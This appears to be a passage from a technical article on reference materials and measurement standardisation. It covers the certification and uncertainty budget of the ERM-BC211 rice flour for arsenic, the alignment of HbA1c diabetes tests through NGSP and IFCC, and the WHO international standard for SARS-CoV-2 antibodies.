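For inorganic arsenic, the bottle averages scattered less than the portions within bottles would predict. This can happen by chance, and it makes the number under the first square root negative. The second formula gives 1.2 per cent. But two of the bottle averages were outliers, and the staff found no technical reason to discard them. They therefore assumed that a bottle's content could lie anywhere within 4.5 per cent of the mean, the distance of the furthest outlier. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 4.5/√3, or 2.6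 per cent. This estimate is probably too cautious, since one odd reading can shift an average of three readings, and Boertz and colleagues acknowledge that the outliers may not reflect the real distribution of arsenic.

The contents of a single bottle also vary slightly from one portion to the next. The staff measured inorganic arsenic 15 times at each of three portion sizes. The standard deviations were about 6.0 micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg) for 50 mg portions, 3.5 for 100 mg and 2.0 for 200 mg. The staff set the minimum portion at 100 mg. The certificate doesn't cover smaller portions, which can give a wrong answer even with a good method.

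### Testing stability

Boertz and colleagues tested for ageing with what is called an isochronous design. They kept bottles at each test temperature for different lengths of time, moved them to −70 °C, where further change should be negligible, and measured them all together at the end. If they had tested a few bottles every month, drift in the instrument would have been mixed up with ageing.

They simulated shipping by keeping bottles at −20, 18 and 60 °C for up to four weeks. Total and inorganic arsenic did not change significantly, but DMA did at 60 °C, so the material has to be shipped cooled. They simulated storage by keeping bottles at −20 and 4 °C for up to two years. DMA changed significantly at 4 °C, so users have to keep the material in a freezer. A laboratory measuring only inorganic arsenic has to follow the same rules, because each bottle carries all three values.

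The absence of a significant trend doesn't prove that nothing changed. A flat line through scattered points could really have a slight slope, and over a long shelf life a slight slope adds up. The uncertainty for storage is the uncertainty of the slope multiplied by the shelf life:

$$u_{storage} = t_{shelf} \times \frac{RSD}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

Here $RSD$ is the relative standard deviation of the results, and the $t_i$ are the storage times. For inorganic arsenic and a shelf life of 24 months, the formula gives an uncertainty of 1.21 per cent. The correction needed to combine the one-year and two-year studies raises this to 1.28 per cent. With the same data, a shelf life of 48 months would roughly double the uncertainty.

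### Measuring the arsenic

The next step is characterisation, which means measuring the property to be certified. The Centre wanted laboratories that used different methods. Most laboratories that measure forms of arsenic use plasma mass spectrometry, so a call for participants, *Arsenic species in rice* (2011), asked for laboratories that used other methods. Participants did not need formal accreditation, but they had to meet the requirements of ISO/IEC 17025 and provide evidence of earlier good results.

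Each laboratory received two bottles and made six measurements over at least two days, with a fresh calibration for each. It also received a disguised sample of an existing certified rice flour, from either NIST or Japan's national metrology institute. The Centre rejected two sets of results, one for inorganic arsenic and one for DMA, because the laboratories had got the disguised sample wrong. It removed no result just for being far from the others. Checking laboratories against a known sample is a better safeguard than the one in the IMEP-112 seaweed test, where the organisers had to decide which experts to believe after seeing that they disagreed.

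However, the rule applied separately to each form of arsenic. Laboratory 21 failed on DMA, but its inorganic arsenic result still counted and was the highest of all. Laboratory 25 failed on inorganic arsenic, but its DMA result still counted and was the lowest. Excluding both results would have changed the two certified values by 2 and 4 µg/kg, well within their uncertainties.

For total arsenic, 13 sets of results averaged 260 µg/kg. One laboratory used neutron activation, which makes the arsenic atoms radioactive and counts the radiation they give off. The method doesn't require dissolving the flour in acid, so it cannot miss arsenic that fails to dissolve. It gave a result of 262 µg/kg.

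The 13 accepted sets for inorganic arsenic ranged from 106 to 146 µg/kg, with a mean of 124 and a standard deviation of 12.8. The typical scatter within a laboratory was only 6.7, so a laboratory's own repeat readings were again a poor guide to its accuracy. The uncertainty of the mean is 12.8 divided by √13, which is 3.6 µg/kg, or 2.9 per cent.

That division assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent and tend to cancel. Boertz and colleagues argue that the variety of methods "virtually rules out" an undetected bias. The comparison between detectors supports them, since the nine sets from mass spectrometry average 122 and the four from other detectors average 129, a gap that could easily be chance. The comparison between extraction methods is less reassuring. The two accepted sets that used plain water gave 142 and 146, while the other 11 average 120. Two results are too few to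 show that water gives high readings, but they leave some doubt. The sets may also be less independent than they appear, since Boertz and colleagues mention 26 laboratories but list only 16 participants.

All eight accepted sets for DMA came from mass spectrometry, despite the call for other techniques, and the Centre could not prove that extraction releases all the DMA from the rice. It therefore certified DMA as a procedure-defined quantity, meaning the amount measured by extraction followed by mass spectrometry. The certified inorganic arsenic and DMA add up to 243 µg/kg, which is 17 µg/kg less than the total arsenic. The uncertainty of that difference is about 21 µg/kg if the errors are independent, so the figures are consistent. However, this comparison would not reveal a loss of a few per cent during extraction.

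### The uncertainty budget

The certified uncertainty combines four terms:

$$u^2 = u_{characterisation}^2 + u_{bottles}^2 + u_{storage}^2 + u_{transport}^2, \qquad U = k \cdot u$$

The coverage factor $k$ is 2.

| Source of uncertainty | Total arsenic | Inorganic arsenic | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | 1.74% | 2.88% | 4.23% |
| Differences between bottles | 1.31% | 2.60% | 2.86% |
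| Storage, 24 months at −20 °C | 1.06% | 1.28% | 1.03% |
| Transport, one week at up to 18 °C | 0.41% | 0.42% | 0.53% |
| Combined, $u$ | 2.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Expanded, $U$ | 4.9% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Certified value (µg/kg) | 260 ± 13 | 124 ± 11 | 119 ± 13 |

For inorganic arsenic the sum is

$$u = \sqrt{2.88^2 + 2.60^2 + 1.28^2 + 0.42^2} \approx 4.1\%$$

Boertz and colleagues treated the uncertainty from transport as negligible and left it out of their totals. Including it raises the expanded uncertainty only from 8.16 to 8.21 per cent, or from about 10.1 to 10.2 µg/kg. They rounded the uncertainty up to 11 µg/kg.

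Characterisation contributes the most uncertainty to all three values. For inorganic arsenic, it accounts for about half of the total variance, and differences between bottles account for another 40 per cent. Recruiting enough laboratories to provide 52 sets of results instead of 13, with the same spread, would therefore have reduced the expanded uncertainty only from 8.2 to 6.5 per cent. Using the 1.2 per cent figure for the bottles instead of the cautious 2.6 would have reduced it to 6.8 per cent with no extra measurements.

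### What the certificate promises

A certificate states a value, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which both hold. NIST's current rice flour is a useful comparison for the Centre's. The table below gives the figures from NIST's certificate, *Standard Reference Material 1568c Rice Flour* (2026), converted to µg/kg.

| | ERM-BC211 | SRM 1568c |
|---|---|---|
| Inorganic arsenic, dry mass (µg/kg) | 124 ± 11 | 166.6 ± 4.9 |
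| Traceable to | International System of Units | International System of Units |
| Smallest portion for inorganic arsenic | 100 mg | 500 mg |
| Storage | −20 °C, in the dark | room temperature |
| Period covered | 24 months in the uncertainty budget, with later monitoring | until 30 March 2032 |

The relative uncertainty is about 9 per cent for the European material and 3 per cent for the American one. NIST and the Japanese institute both measured inorganic arsenic in SRM 1568c by liquid chromatography with plasma mass spectrometry. Two national institutes are likely to agree more closely than a varied group of food laboratories, but relying on one technique gives less protection against systematic error in that technique.

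The certified value of ERM-BC211 is traceable to the unit of mass because many of the laboratories that measured it used calibration solutions whose makers had compared them with an arsenic solution certified by NIST. Boertz and colleagues nevertheless advise against calibrating instruments with the rice itself. It is mainly meant for testing methods that have already been calibrated.

NIST's certificate for SRM 1568c becomes void if the user stores the flour improperly, contaminates it or alters it. The user also has to correct for moisture, since about 10 per cent of the flour is water. A laboratory that forgot to do so would report about 151 µg/kg instead of 167 and might look for a fault in its chemistry.

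### Checking a method for bias

To check for bias, a laboratory measures the material and compares its mean, $x$, with the certified value, $x_{CRM}$:

$$\Delta = |x - x_{CRM}|, \qquad U_\Delta = 2\sqrt{u(x)^2 + u_{CRM}^2}$$

If $\Delta$ is no larger than $U_\Delta$, the laboratory has found no significant bias. This test is essentially the En score with a certified value in place of the assigned value.

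The European Commission's *Porovnanie výsledkov meraní s certifikovanou hodnotou* (2005), a short Slovak guide to comparing measurements with a certified value, gives an example with PCB 52, an industrial pollutant, in pork fat. The certified value is 12.9 ± 0.9 µg/kg, so its standard uncertainty is half of 0.9, or 0.45. A laboratory made six measurements over three weeks, with a mean of 14.3 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so the uncertainty of the mean is 1.8/√6, or 0.74. The mean differs from the certified value by 1.4, and the expanded uncertainty of that difference is 2 × √(0.74² + 0.45²), or 1.7. Because the difference is smaller than its expanded uncertainty, the laboratory has found no significant bias, although its mean is 11 per cent above the certified value.

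As with a zeta score, the result of the check depends on a realistic estimate of the laboratory's own uncertainty. If a full uncertainty calculation is not available, the Commission recommends taking the estimate from long-term quality control records. The scatter of the measurements made for the check is only a very rough substitute. It usually understates the uncertainty, which can cause a false alarm.

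The uncertainty of the certified value also limits how small a bias the check can detect. Suppose a laboratory measures inorganic arsenic in ERM-BC211 and gets 110 µg/kg with a standard uncertainty of 5. The difference from the certified value is 14, which is less than its expanded uncertainty of 2 × √(5² + 5.5²), or 14.9, so the laboratory passes. If the same method were low by the same percentage on SRM 1568c, it would give about 148 instead of 167. The difference would be 19 and its expanded uncertainty only 14, so the laboratory would detect the bias. Even a laboratory with perfect precision could not use ERM-BC211 to detect a bias of less than about 9 per cent.

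### Certified materials and ordinary check samples

A laboratory can make its own check sample by grinding a sack of rice and measuring a portion every week. If the results drift upwards, something has probably changed in the method. But a constant bias in the method will never show, because the laboratory used that same method to assign the sample's value.

ISO 17034, *General requirements for the competence of reference material producers* (2016), defines a reference material as a material that is homogeneous and stable enough for its intended use. A certified reference material must also have a property value obtained by a metrologically valid procedure, and a certificate that gives the value, its uncertainty and a statement of traceability. The leftover IMEP-107 rice falls between the two categories because it had an assigned value and an uncertainty but no certificate.

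A reference material can have both certified and non-certified values. When NIST first issued the certificate for SRM 1568c in October 2022, the values for the forms of arsenic were non-certified. NIST considers such values good enough for developing methods and controlling a process, but they provide no traceability to the International System of Units. In March 2026, NIST upgraded them to certified values without changing the flour. *Certification of Standard Reference Material® 1568c Rice Flour*, by Barber, Bryan Sallee and colleagues, had relied on measurements by NIST and on interlaboratory exercises. The revised report, by Wood, Barber and colleagues, adds the measurements from Japan, which probably made the upgrade possible.

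### What ISO 17034 and ISO 33405 require

Under ISO 17034, the producer must protect its impartiality, plan and control production, assess homogeneity and stability, and handle complaints. It may contract out the processing, testing, characterisation and storage, so it does not need its own laboratory, but it must check that the contractors are competent, for example from their results in proficiency tests. The producer itself must plan the production, choose the contractors, assign the values and uncertainties, and authorise the certificate, so customers know that it is responsible for the certified values.

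ISO 33405, which replaced an older guide in 2024, contains the technical methods. ISO's *Reference materials* (2024) covers how to assess homogeneity and stability, assign values and evaluate their uncertainty. Its final draft, also called *Reference materials* (2024), describes several ways to obtain a certified value. One laboratory may use a single reference procedure or transfer a value from a closely matched material. Several methods of demonstrable accuracy may also be combined, as for inorganic arsenic in ERM-BC211. For a quantity defined by the procedure used to measure it, the draft describes using a network of competent laboratories.

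The Centre made ERM-BC211 under the predecessors of both standards, but the main steps were the same. They all require the producer to set aside a fixed stock and test samples from it, which is not obviously possible for an AI model that its developer keeps updating. DIN's *General requirements for the competence of reference material producers* (2025), a notice from the German standards body, records that work on a revision of ISO 17034 began in December 2025.

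### When a batch degrades or runs out

Stability tests made before certification can only predict how a material will age, so producers keep testing it after they start selling it. NIST has committed to monitoring SRM 1568c until it expires and issuing an amended certificate if it finds a change that affects the values. Users have to check NIST's website for the latest certificate, because the one that came with the bottle may be out of date. The final draft of ISO 33405 includes guidance on how often to test and what to do about a significant trend. A producer may be able to prevent the change with colder storage, as the Centre did for DMA. Otherwise it can increase the uncertainty to cover the change, shorten the shelf life or withdraw the value.

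A batch that runs out cannot be copied exactly, because the next lot of rice will contain a different amount of arsenic. According to NIST's *Standard Reference Material 1568b Rice Flour*, a manufacturer prepared the 1568b flour from a single lot of river rice. For SRM 1568c, NIST blended 88 kg of brown rice flour from several commercial products, enough for at most 1,760 bottles. The new flour had to be tested separately and assigned its own values.

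Laboratories can still compare results across the two batches, because both sets of certified values are traceable to the same units. A control chart is harder to carry over, since it records a laboratory's results on one material. A laboratory that wants a continuous record should measure the old and new flours side by side before the old one runs out.

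## HbA1c: aligning diabetes tests that measured different things

Inorganic arsenic was well defined before anyone certified a rice flour for it. Laboratories that tested the blood of people with diabetes had a harder problem in the 1980s, because their methods did not all measure the same substance. Their results now agree closely, and they began aligning them before chemists had settled exactly what the test should measure.

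### One blood sample, several quantities

Glucose in the blood slowly attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, to form glycated haemoglobin. Red cells live for about 120 days, so the share of haemoglobin that is glycated reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past eight to twelve weeks (Genzen and Sacks, 2024). An ordinary glucose test measures only the level when the blood is drawn. Commercial tests for glycated haemoglobin appeared in 1978.

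HbA1c is haemoglobin with glucose attached at one particular place, the end of the protein's beta chain. But glucose also attaches at about 15 other places on the molecule, and other substances in the blood alter haemoglobin too. What a laboratory measures therefore depends on how its method picks out the glycated molecules. Weykamp, in *HbA1c*, a review of the test, describes the main types:

- Ion-exchange chromatography separates forms of haemoglobin by electrical charge. In older versions, two other altered forms came through together with HbA1c and inflated the result.
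- Affinity chromatography uses boronic acid, which holds on to haemoglobin with glucose attached at any of the places.
- Immunoassays use antibodies that bind to the glycated end of the beta chain. They need a separate measurement of total haemoglobin to work out the percentage.

Two competent laboratories could therefore report different percentages for the same blood, just as they could report different lead levels for the same water if one measured dissolved lead and the other total lead. Some laboratories called their result HbA1c, while others reported HbA1 (a group of fractions that includes HbA1c) or total glycated haemoglobin.

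In 1989 the College of American Pathologists, which runs the main US proficiency surveys for this test, began grouping results by the component each laboratory measured. It also switched to a sample material that it expected to work better with all the methods. *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results* (Naito, Goldstein and colleagues, 1991) reports that laboratories using some of the methods then agreed more closely. The differences between types of method also came closer to those found with fresh blood, so the old samples had probably caused part of the disagreement. But the variation within and between method types was "still very great".

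In 1993, only half of the surveyed laboratories reported HbA1c or an equivalent (Little, 2003, *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*). A doctor could not safely compare a patient's result with one from another hospital or with a target in a published guideline.

### Tying every method to a clinical trial

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), a nine-year US study that ended in 1993, showed that the risk of damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves was closely related to HbA1c. This gave doctors good reason to set treatment targets, but the targets applied only to results from the trial's method, an ion-exchange column called Bio-Rex 70.

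That method was not specific to HbA1c, but a committee of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry recommended it as an interim reference while chemists looked for a better one. NGSP's *Background*, a history by the programme that grew out of this decision, gives two reasons. The method was still in use in a follow-up study of the trial's patients, so standardisation could begin quickly. And a laboratory whose results matched the trial's could tell patients what a result meant for their risk of complications.

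A reference method also has to stay the same over time. Steffes, Cleary and colleagues found that quality-control values for the trial's measurements stayed constant over 20 years. Four studies of people without diabetes gave nearly identical averages of 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.0 per cent. A method that always includes the same unwanted fractions can still rank patients consistently and show whether they are improving.

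The simplest way to align the other methods would have been for every laboratory to adjust its instrument to a universal calibrator, a single material with an agreed value. This worked for some methods but not others, because processed materials can behave differently from patients' blood. The committee therefore proposed that manufacturers calibrate their own products, using materials suited to each, and then verify the calibration by comparing results on fresh blood samples with those from the DCCT method.

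The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, now called simply NGSP, began this work in 1996. Its primary reference laboratories run the DCCT method. Its secondary reference laboratories use other methods aligned with the DCCT method. They help manufacturers calibrate their products, and they supply the comparison data for certification. Each year, a manufacturer must come within 5 per cent of the expected result on at least 36 of 40 samples to keep its certificate.

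Little reports that by the end of 2002, 97 per cent of about 2,000 surveyed laboratories used a certified method and 98 per cent reported HbA1c or an equivalent. The average for every certified method was within 0.8 percentage points of the target. This was a great improvement, but the 0.8-point margin was still larger than the 0.5-point change between two tests that doctors, according to Weykamp, generally treat as a real change in a patient's condition.

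### Defining the molecule

The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) took the opposite approach and started by defining what the tests should measure. Its working group, established in 1995, defined HbA1c as haemoglobin irreversibly glycated at the end of one or both beta chains, whether or not it also carries glucose elsewhere.

The group then built a reference method for that molecule. An enzyme cuts a fragment of six amino acids off the end of each beta chain. Laboratories then use mass spectrometry or capillary electrophoresis to measure the ratio of fragments with glucose to fragments without it. The method measures only these fragments, so it does not count glucose attached elsewhere on the molecule. The laboratories calibrate the method with mixtures of purified HbA1c and purified unglycated haemoglobin, so its results are traceable to a known substance. They use it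 to assign values to panels of whole blood, which manufacturers use to calibrate their products.

The new method gave lower numbers for the same blood. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* puts the difference at 1.5 to 2 percentage points throughout the range, which is large on a scale where 5 per cent is normal and 7 per cent is a common treatment target. The early plan was to keep reporting percentages. For the new method, *Standardization of HbA1c and Optimal Range of Monitoring* gives an expected normal range of 3 to 4 per cent and an expected treatment target of 5 per cent.

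This could have been dangerous, because a patient at the target of 7 per cent would have received a result of 5.3, which a doctor used to the old scale would take as nearly normal. In 2007 the IFCC avoided the confusion by recommending different units, millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol). The same patient's result in these units is 53, which is unlikely to be mistaken for a result on the old scale.

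### Why both scales survived

The two networks measured the same blood samples and derived a conversion, which they call the master equation:

$$\text{NGSP (\%)} = 0.09148 \times \text{IFCC (mmol/mol)} + 2.152$$

For 48 mmol/mol, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes, it gives

$$0.09148 \times 48 + 2.152 = 4.391 + 2.152 \approx 6.5\%$$

Since 48 mmol/mol is 4.8 per cent of the haemoglobin, the NGSP figure is about 1.7 points higher than the true percentage of HbA1c. If the linear relationship held down to zero, blood with no HbA1c would score 2.15 per cent on the NGSP scale. This is roughly what one would expect of a reference method that also measures other substances.

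The constant 2.152 also makes relative errors look smaller in NGSP units. A spread of 3 per cent around an NGSP value of 6.54 is 0.196 points. On the IFCC scale this is 0.196/0.09148, or 2.1 mmol/mol, which is 4.5 per cent of the equivalent value, 48. Weykamp therefore gives two goals for the spread between laboratories that use the same method, 4.5 per cent in IFCC units and 3 per cent in NGSP units. A reader who didn't know this would think the NGSP laboratories were better.

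A consensus statement by the IFCC and the major diabetes organisations called the IFCC method "the only valid anchor" for standardisation, and by the usual standards of metrology the IFCC scale should have replaced the DCCT scale. The statement instead asked laboratories to report results on both scales, because doctors and patients resisted a change of units and the treatment targets and the evidence behind them were in DCCT numbers. Weykamp notes that many found this impractical and often reported only one.

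The equation links NGSP results to a well-defined molecule and IFCC results to the trials that show what the results mean for health. The networks check the equation twice a year by exchanging samples. *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c* describes 12 of these exchanges, which included unknown samples to test the laboratories, known samples as controls, and stored calibrators to test stability. NGSP (2025) reports that the equation remains very stable after more than 20 years.

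Laboratories can therefore agree by convention before anyone has defined the quantity well. Any stable method would have worked, and national programmes in Sweden and Japan used other reference methods, which gave different results. The US convention was backed by a trial that had followed patients for years, so its results had a known relation to patients' health even though the quantity was imperfectly defined. Without such data, laboratories could have agreed just as closely on a number that did not predict health.

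### When the sample causes the disagreement

The samples in a proficiency test need to be commutable, meaning that each method responds to them as it does to a patient's blood. Organisers often freeze-dry blood or add preservatives to keep it stable in the post, and this can change how a method responds to it. Chemists call such changes matrix effects, the matrix being everything in the sample other than the substance being measured.

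Suppose methods A and B both give 7.0 per cent for a patient's fresh blood. Freeze-drying the blood for a survey alters some of the haemoglobin so that A measures it as HbA1c, but does not affect B's result. On the survey sample, A gives 7.8 and B gives 7.0, a disagreement that does not occur with fresh blood. If A's manufacturer then subtracts 0.8 from every result, A will match B on the survey sample but give 6.2 instead of 7.0 for the patient's fresh blood.

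The opposite error is harder to notice. If method C reads 0.6 too low on patients' blood, and processing the survey material raises C's result by 0.6, the survey will show no error. Commutability therefore depends on both the material and the method. The same material may be suitable for B but misleading for A and C, so its commutability has to be checked again for each new method.

Even fresh blood can be unsuitable for checking a test's accuracy. NGSP's *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH2 Survey Data* (2013) describes a 2013 survey in which 13 laboratories using a small portable test averaged 7.43 per cent on blood with a reference value of 8.05, the largest error of any method. The manufacturer had shown that EDTA, a chemical that stops blood from clotting, lowered the test's results. The survey blood contained EDTA, but the test's routine finger-prick samples did not, so the survey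 could not show whether the test was accurate in normal use.

Organisers who distrust their samples often use peer-group grading, comparing each laboratory only with others that use the same method. If processing the samples shifts every result from that method equally, the comparison cancels out the shift, but it also cancels out any real bias in the method. Peer-group grading can therefore show that a laboratory is using its instrument as others do, but not whether the instrument gives correct results.

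### Fresh blood and reference values

The College of American Pathologists began a pilot survey with fresh blood in 1996. A supplier now finds donors and pools their blood to reach the HbA1c levels the College wants, and couriers deliver the samples cold. Reference laboratories set the target values. In the survey described in *Hemoglobin A1c Results and HbAS specimen* (2019), eight secondary reference laboratories each measured every sample in triplicate on two days, and the mean of all the results became the target. In 2013, with seven methods, the target of 8.05 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.01 to 8.09.

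For one sample in 2021, the reference measurements varied so much that the organisers assigned no target. The participants' results for that sample also varied more, with a relative standard deviation of 4.0 per cent, compared with 2.4 to 2.7 per cent for the other four samples in the same mailing.

This system is partly circular, because the secondary reference laboratories help manufacturers calibrate their methods and also set the targets for the survey. If the laboratories all drifted together, the methods and targets would drift with them, and the survey would not detect it. The comparisons with the IFCC network guard against this. NGSP also keeps frozen blood at three levels, which its reference laboratories measure monthly or quarterly. It measured one stock from 2010 to 2019 and its replacement from 2018 onwards, so the two overlapped.

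For the first decade, the College used fresh blood but kept peer-group grading. In 2007, it switched to accuracy-based grading, which compares every laboratory with the reference value, whatever its method.

*College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) lists results from about 2,500 laboratories in the second survey of 2026. For a sample with a reference value of 9.71 per cent, the 205 laboratories using the Tosoh G8 analyser averaged 10.18, with a relative standard deviation of 1.4 per cent. If they had been graded against their own average with a 6 per cent allowance, any result from 9.57 to 10.79 would have passed. A laboratory that reported 10.5 would therefore have passed despite being 8 per cent too high, while one that reported 9.5 would have failed even though it was closer to the reference value than the group's average was.

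### Tightening the limits

The College first allowed a wide margin of error, then narrowed it in steps. The limits are percentages of the target value, so the table also shows the largest error they allow in a sample with a target of 6.5 per cent HbA1c.

| Year | Limit | Largest permitted error at 6.5% HbA1c (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ±15% | 0.98 |
| 2008 | ±12% | 0.78 |
| 2009 | ±10% | 0.65 |
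| 2010 | ±8% | 0.52 |
| 2011 | ±7% | 0.46 |
| 2014 | ±6% | 0.39 |

(NGSP's report on the December 2013 survey already gives 6 per cent as the current limit, so the last step may have come slightly earlier.)

The first limit was easy to meet, and 99 per cent of laboratories passed. With the limit at 6 per cent, 94.4 to 96 per cent passed on each sample in late 2013, and 96.8 to 98.8 per cent passed in the second survey of 2026. The pass rate has hardly changed since 2007, although the permitted error has fallen by more than half. The relative standard deviation of all results is a better measure of progress. It fell from 3.5 to 4.2 per cent in 2010 to 2.5 to 3.0 per cent in 2026, mostly before 2020.

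Stricter grading probably contributed, since accuracy-based results show manufacturers where their methods are biased. But NGSP was tightening its certification rules over the same period, and the survey data don't show how much each change contributed. Some biases remain. The Tosoh G8 averaged 0.36 percentage points too high on a sample near 8 per cent in late 2013, and 0.34 too high on a similar one in 2026. Both errors are within the 6 per cent limit, so there was little pressure to correct them.

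They can still matter to a patient near the threshold. One of the 2026 samples had a reference value of 6.34 per cent, below the 6.5 that indicates diabetes. Laboratories with the Tosoh G8 averaged 6.55 and those with Vitros analysers averaged 6.17. A person with that blood would typically have tested above the threshold on the Tosoh and well below it on a Vitros. Both averages were comfortably within the survey's limits.

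### The US limits since 2025

Federal rules on proficiency testing did not cover HbA1c for decades, because few laboratories used the test when the government drafted the rules under a 1988 law. In 2019 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, proposed to add HbA1c with a limit of ±10 per cent. The College had abandoned that limit nine years earlier. Almost all of the 107 comments the agency received on HbA1c opposed the limit.

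The agency settled on ±8 per cent in 2022 because it worried that a stricter limit would reduce access to testing. The rule took effect on 1 January 2025. Genzen and Sacks add a technical reason. The rule had to cover every proficiency scheme, including those whose samples are not commutable, and in simulations laboratories did worse with such samples. A single national limit therefore had to allow for errors from the samples as well as from the laboratories.

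As a provider of proficiency tests, the College must grade by the federal limit and cannot fail a laboratory that meets it. But the College also accredits laboratories, and an accreditor may set stricter requirements. Its reports now show whether each result passes at 8 per cent and at 6 per cent. Accredited laboratories in the main survey must show that they pass at 6 per cent and document what they did about any result outside that limit (NGSP, 2026). The College considered a 5 per cent limit in 2020 but had no plans to adopt it as of July 2025.

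More than 425 laboratories outside the United States still receive freeze-dried samples, because fresh blood is difficult to ship abroad. The College does not grade results from these samples against reference values. At NGSP's 2025 meeting, members of the IFCC network suggested calculating that comparison anyway, alongside the peer-group result, and the College may try it.

### Patients the survey does not represent

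The fresh-blood samples come from donors with ordinary haemoglobin. Many people have inherited variants, such as the sickle-cell variant, that interfere with some methods. When the College included blood with sickle-cell trait (one copy of that variant) in 2012, the relative standard deviation was 5.6 per cent for that sample, against 3.7 and 3.9 per cent for the other two. The College doesn't use such blood for grading, since every laboratory with an affected method would fail, and its supplier cannot find enough donors with the other variants. A good score is therefore little evidence of how a method performs for these patients.

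An accurate HbA1c result can also mislead about blood sugar. If a person's red cells die early, glucose has less time to attach to them, and the result will be too low for that person's average glucose. Iron-deficiency anaemia can make the result too high. Better agreement between laboratories does not correct these errors, because HbA1c is an imperfect guide to average glucose even when it is measured accurately.

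NGSP certification is also limited, because it tests a method at the manufacturer's site, with one instrument and one batch of chemicals under the best conditions. In July 2025 Britain's medicines regulator warned that the Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210 analyser had been reading high. NHSScotland Assure's *Device Safety Information* (2025) reports that some patients were wrongly diagnosed with diabetes or pre-diabetes. According to the medical magazine Pulse, a BBC investigation found that 55,000 people would need further tests because of faulty machines at 16 hospital trusts, and some patients had taken medicine they did not need. In the second US survey of 2026, the 46 laboratories using the same model averaged slightly below the reference value on all five samples. Rohlfing advises laboratories to look at a method's survey results over several years as well as its certificate.

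## Covid-19 antibodies: a reference standard for a changing virus

Chemists cannot define the antibodies that protect a person against a virus as one kind of molecule and count them, as they eventually could with HbA1c. The serum of a recovered patient contains many different antibodies, which attach to different parts of the virus, and only some of them stop it from infecting cells. Even if a laboratory could weigh them all, their total mass would not show how well the serum works.

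Laboratories therefore measure how well the serum blocks infection. In a neutralisation test, a technician dilutes the serum in steps, mixes each dilution with the same amount of virus and adds the mixture to living cells. The result is a titre, usually the dilution at which the serum still blocks half of the infection. A titre of 800 means that serum diluted 800-fold still blocks half. But the titre also depends on the cells, the amount of virus and the time allowed, so two laboratories can get very different titres for the same serum.

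In *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines*, Knezevic, Mattiuzzo and colleagues (2022) describe the confusion this caused in three vaccine trials published in 2020. Four weeks after vaccination in the Oxford trial, one neutralisation test gave an average titre of 218. Another, which required the serum to block 80 per cent of the infection, gave 51. Binding tests, which measure how much antibody sticks to a chosen viral protein, gave 157 for the Oxford vaccine after one dose and 14,703 for one form of the Russian vaccine after two. Each laboratory had its own units, so the figures did not show which vaccine produced more antibody.

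### A unit defined by a stored material

The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with this by choosing a natural material, storing a batch of it in sealed ampoules and assigning each ampoule a number of International Units (IU). Laboratories measure other samples relative to that material. The number is arbitrary, and doubling it would double every result but leave the ratios between results unchanged.

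The WHO standard's value is a definition, so WHO's manual on antibody standards (WHO, 2022) attaches no measurement uncertainty to it. Secondary standards, which national authorities and manufacturers calibrate against the WHO material, do have a measurement uncertainty. The chain of calibrations therefore ends at an ampoule rather than a unit of mass. A metal cylinder defined the kilogram in much the same way until 2019, but measuring with a biological standard uses it up.

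### The first standard

Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC) makes and distributes these materials for WHO. About three months after WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, NIBSC and a vaccine-funding coalition offered laboratories an interim reagent, plasma from a single recovered patient. It was poorly characterised, but more than 250 users received it.

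In July 2020 an international study began testing a better candidate (NIBSC code 20/136), a pool of plasma from 11 recovered patients. Knezevic and colleagues report that 44 laboratories in 15 countries took part, while an overview by WHO (2020) gives 51. Both give 125 methods, of which 78 were ELISAs (a common type of binding test), 27 were neutralisation tests and 20 were other kinds. The participants measured the candidate and a set of comparison samples by their usual methods. Knezevic and colleagues report that the live-virus results were much less spread out when expressed relative to the candidate.

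WHO's expert committee established the standard on 10 December 2020 and assigned it 250 IU per ampoule for neutralising activity. According to the NIBSC instructions quoted in *Calibration of two validated SARS-CoV-2 pseudovirus neutralization assays for COVID-19 vaccine evaluation*, an ampoule holds the freeze-dried equivalent of 0.25 millilitres of plasma, so the concentration is 1,000 IU/mL. In the same study, the interim reagent measured 1,300 IU/mL against the new standard, so users of the reagent could convert their earlier results.

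### Converting the results of two laboratories

A laboratory tests the standard alongside its samples and calculates

$$\text{potency (IU/mL)} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{titre of the sample}}{\text{titre of the standard}}$$

Suppose two laboratories test the same patient's serum, and laboratory B uses more virus, so its titres are lower:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Titre of the standard | 2,000 | 500 |
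| Titre of the patient's serum | 800 | 220 |
| Potency of the serum (IU/mL) | 400 | 440 |

The titres differ by a factor of 3.6 and the converted results by a factor of 1.1. Dividing by the standard's titre removes any effect that raises or lowers the sample's and the standard's titres in the same proportion, but it doesn't remove random error.

Coombes, Bewley and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Biological Impact of SARS-CoV-2 Genetic Variation*, measured the improvement using plasma from 11 people who had recovered in the first months of the pandemic. Two British government laboratories tested the samples. Against the original virus, the coefficient of variation fell from 40.4 per cent for the titres to 22.5 per cent after conversion to IU/mL. Both laboratories grew the virus in the same way and used the same type of test, so the results don't show how well the conversion works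 between very different methods.

The conversion also assumes that the sample behaves like a stronger or weaker dilution of the standard. If it doesn't, the result depends on the dilution at which the laboratory compares them. In *Harmonization of Multiple SARS-CoV-2 Reference Materials Using the WHO IS (NIBSC 20/136)*, the laboratories checked for this by comparing the slopes of the dilution curves, and excluded any sample whose slope was less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 times that of the standard.

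### When the virus changed

WHO designated the first variant of concern, now called Alpha, in the same month it established the standard. All 11 donors had caught earlier forms of the virus.

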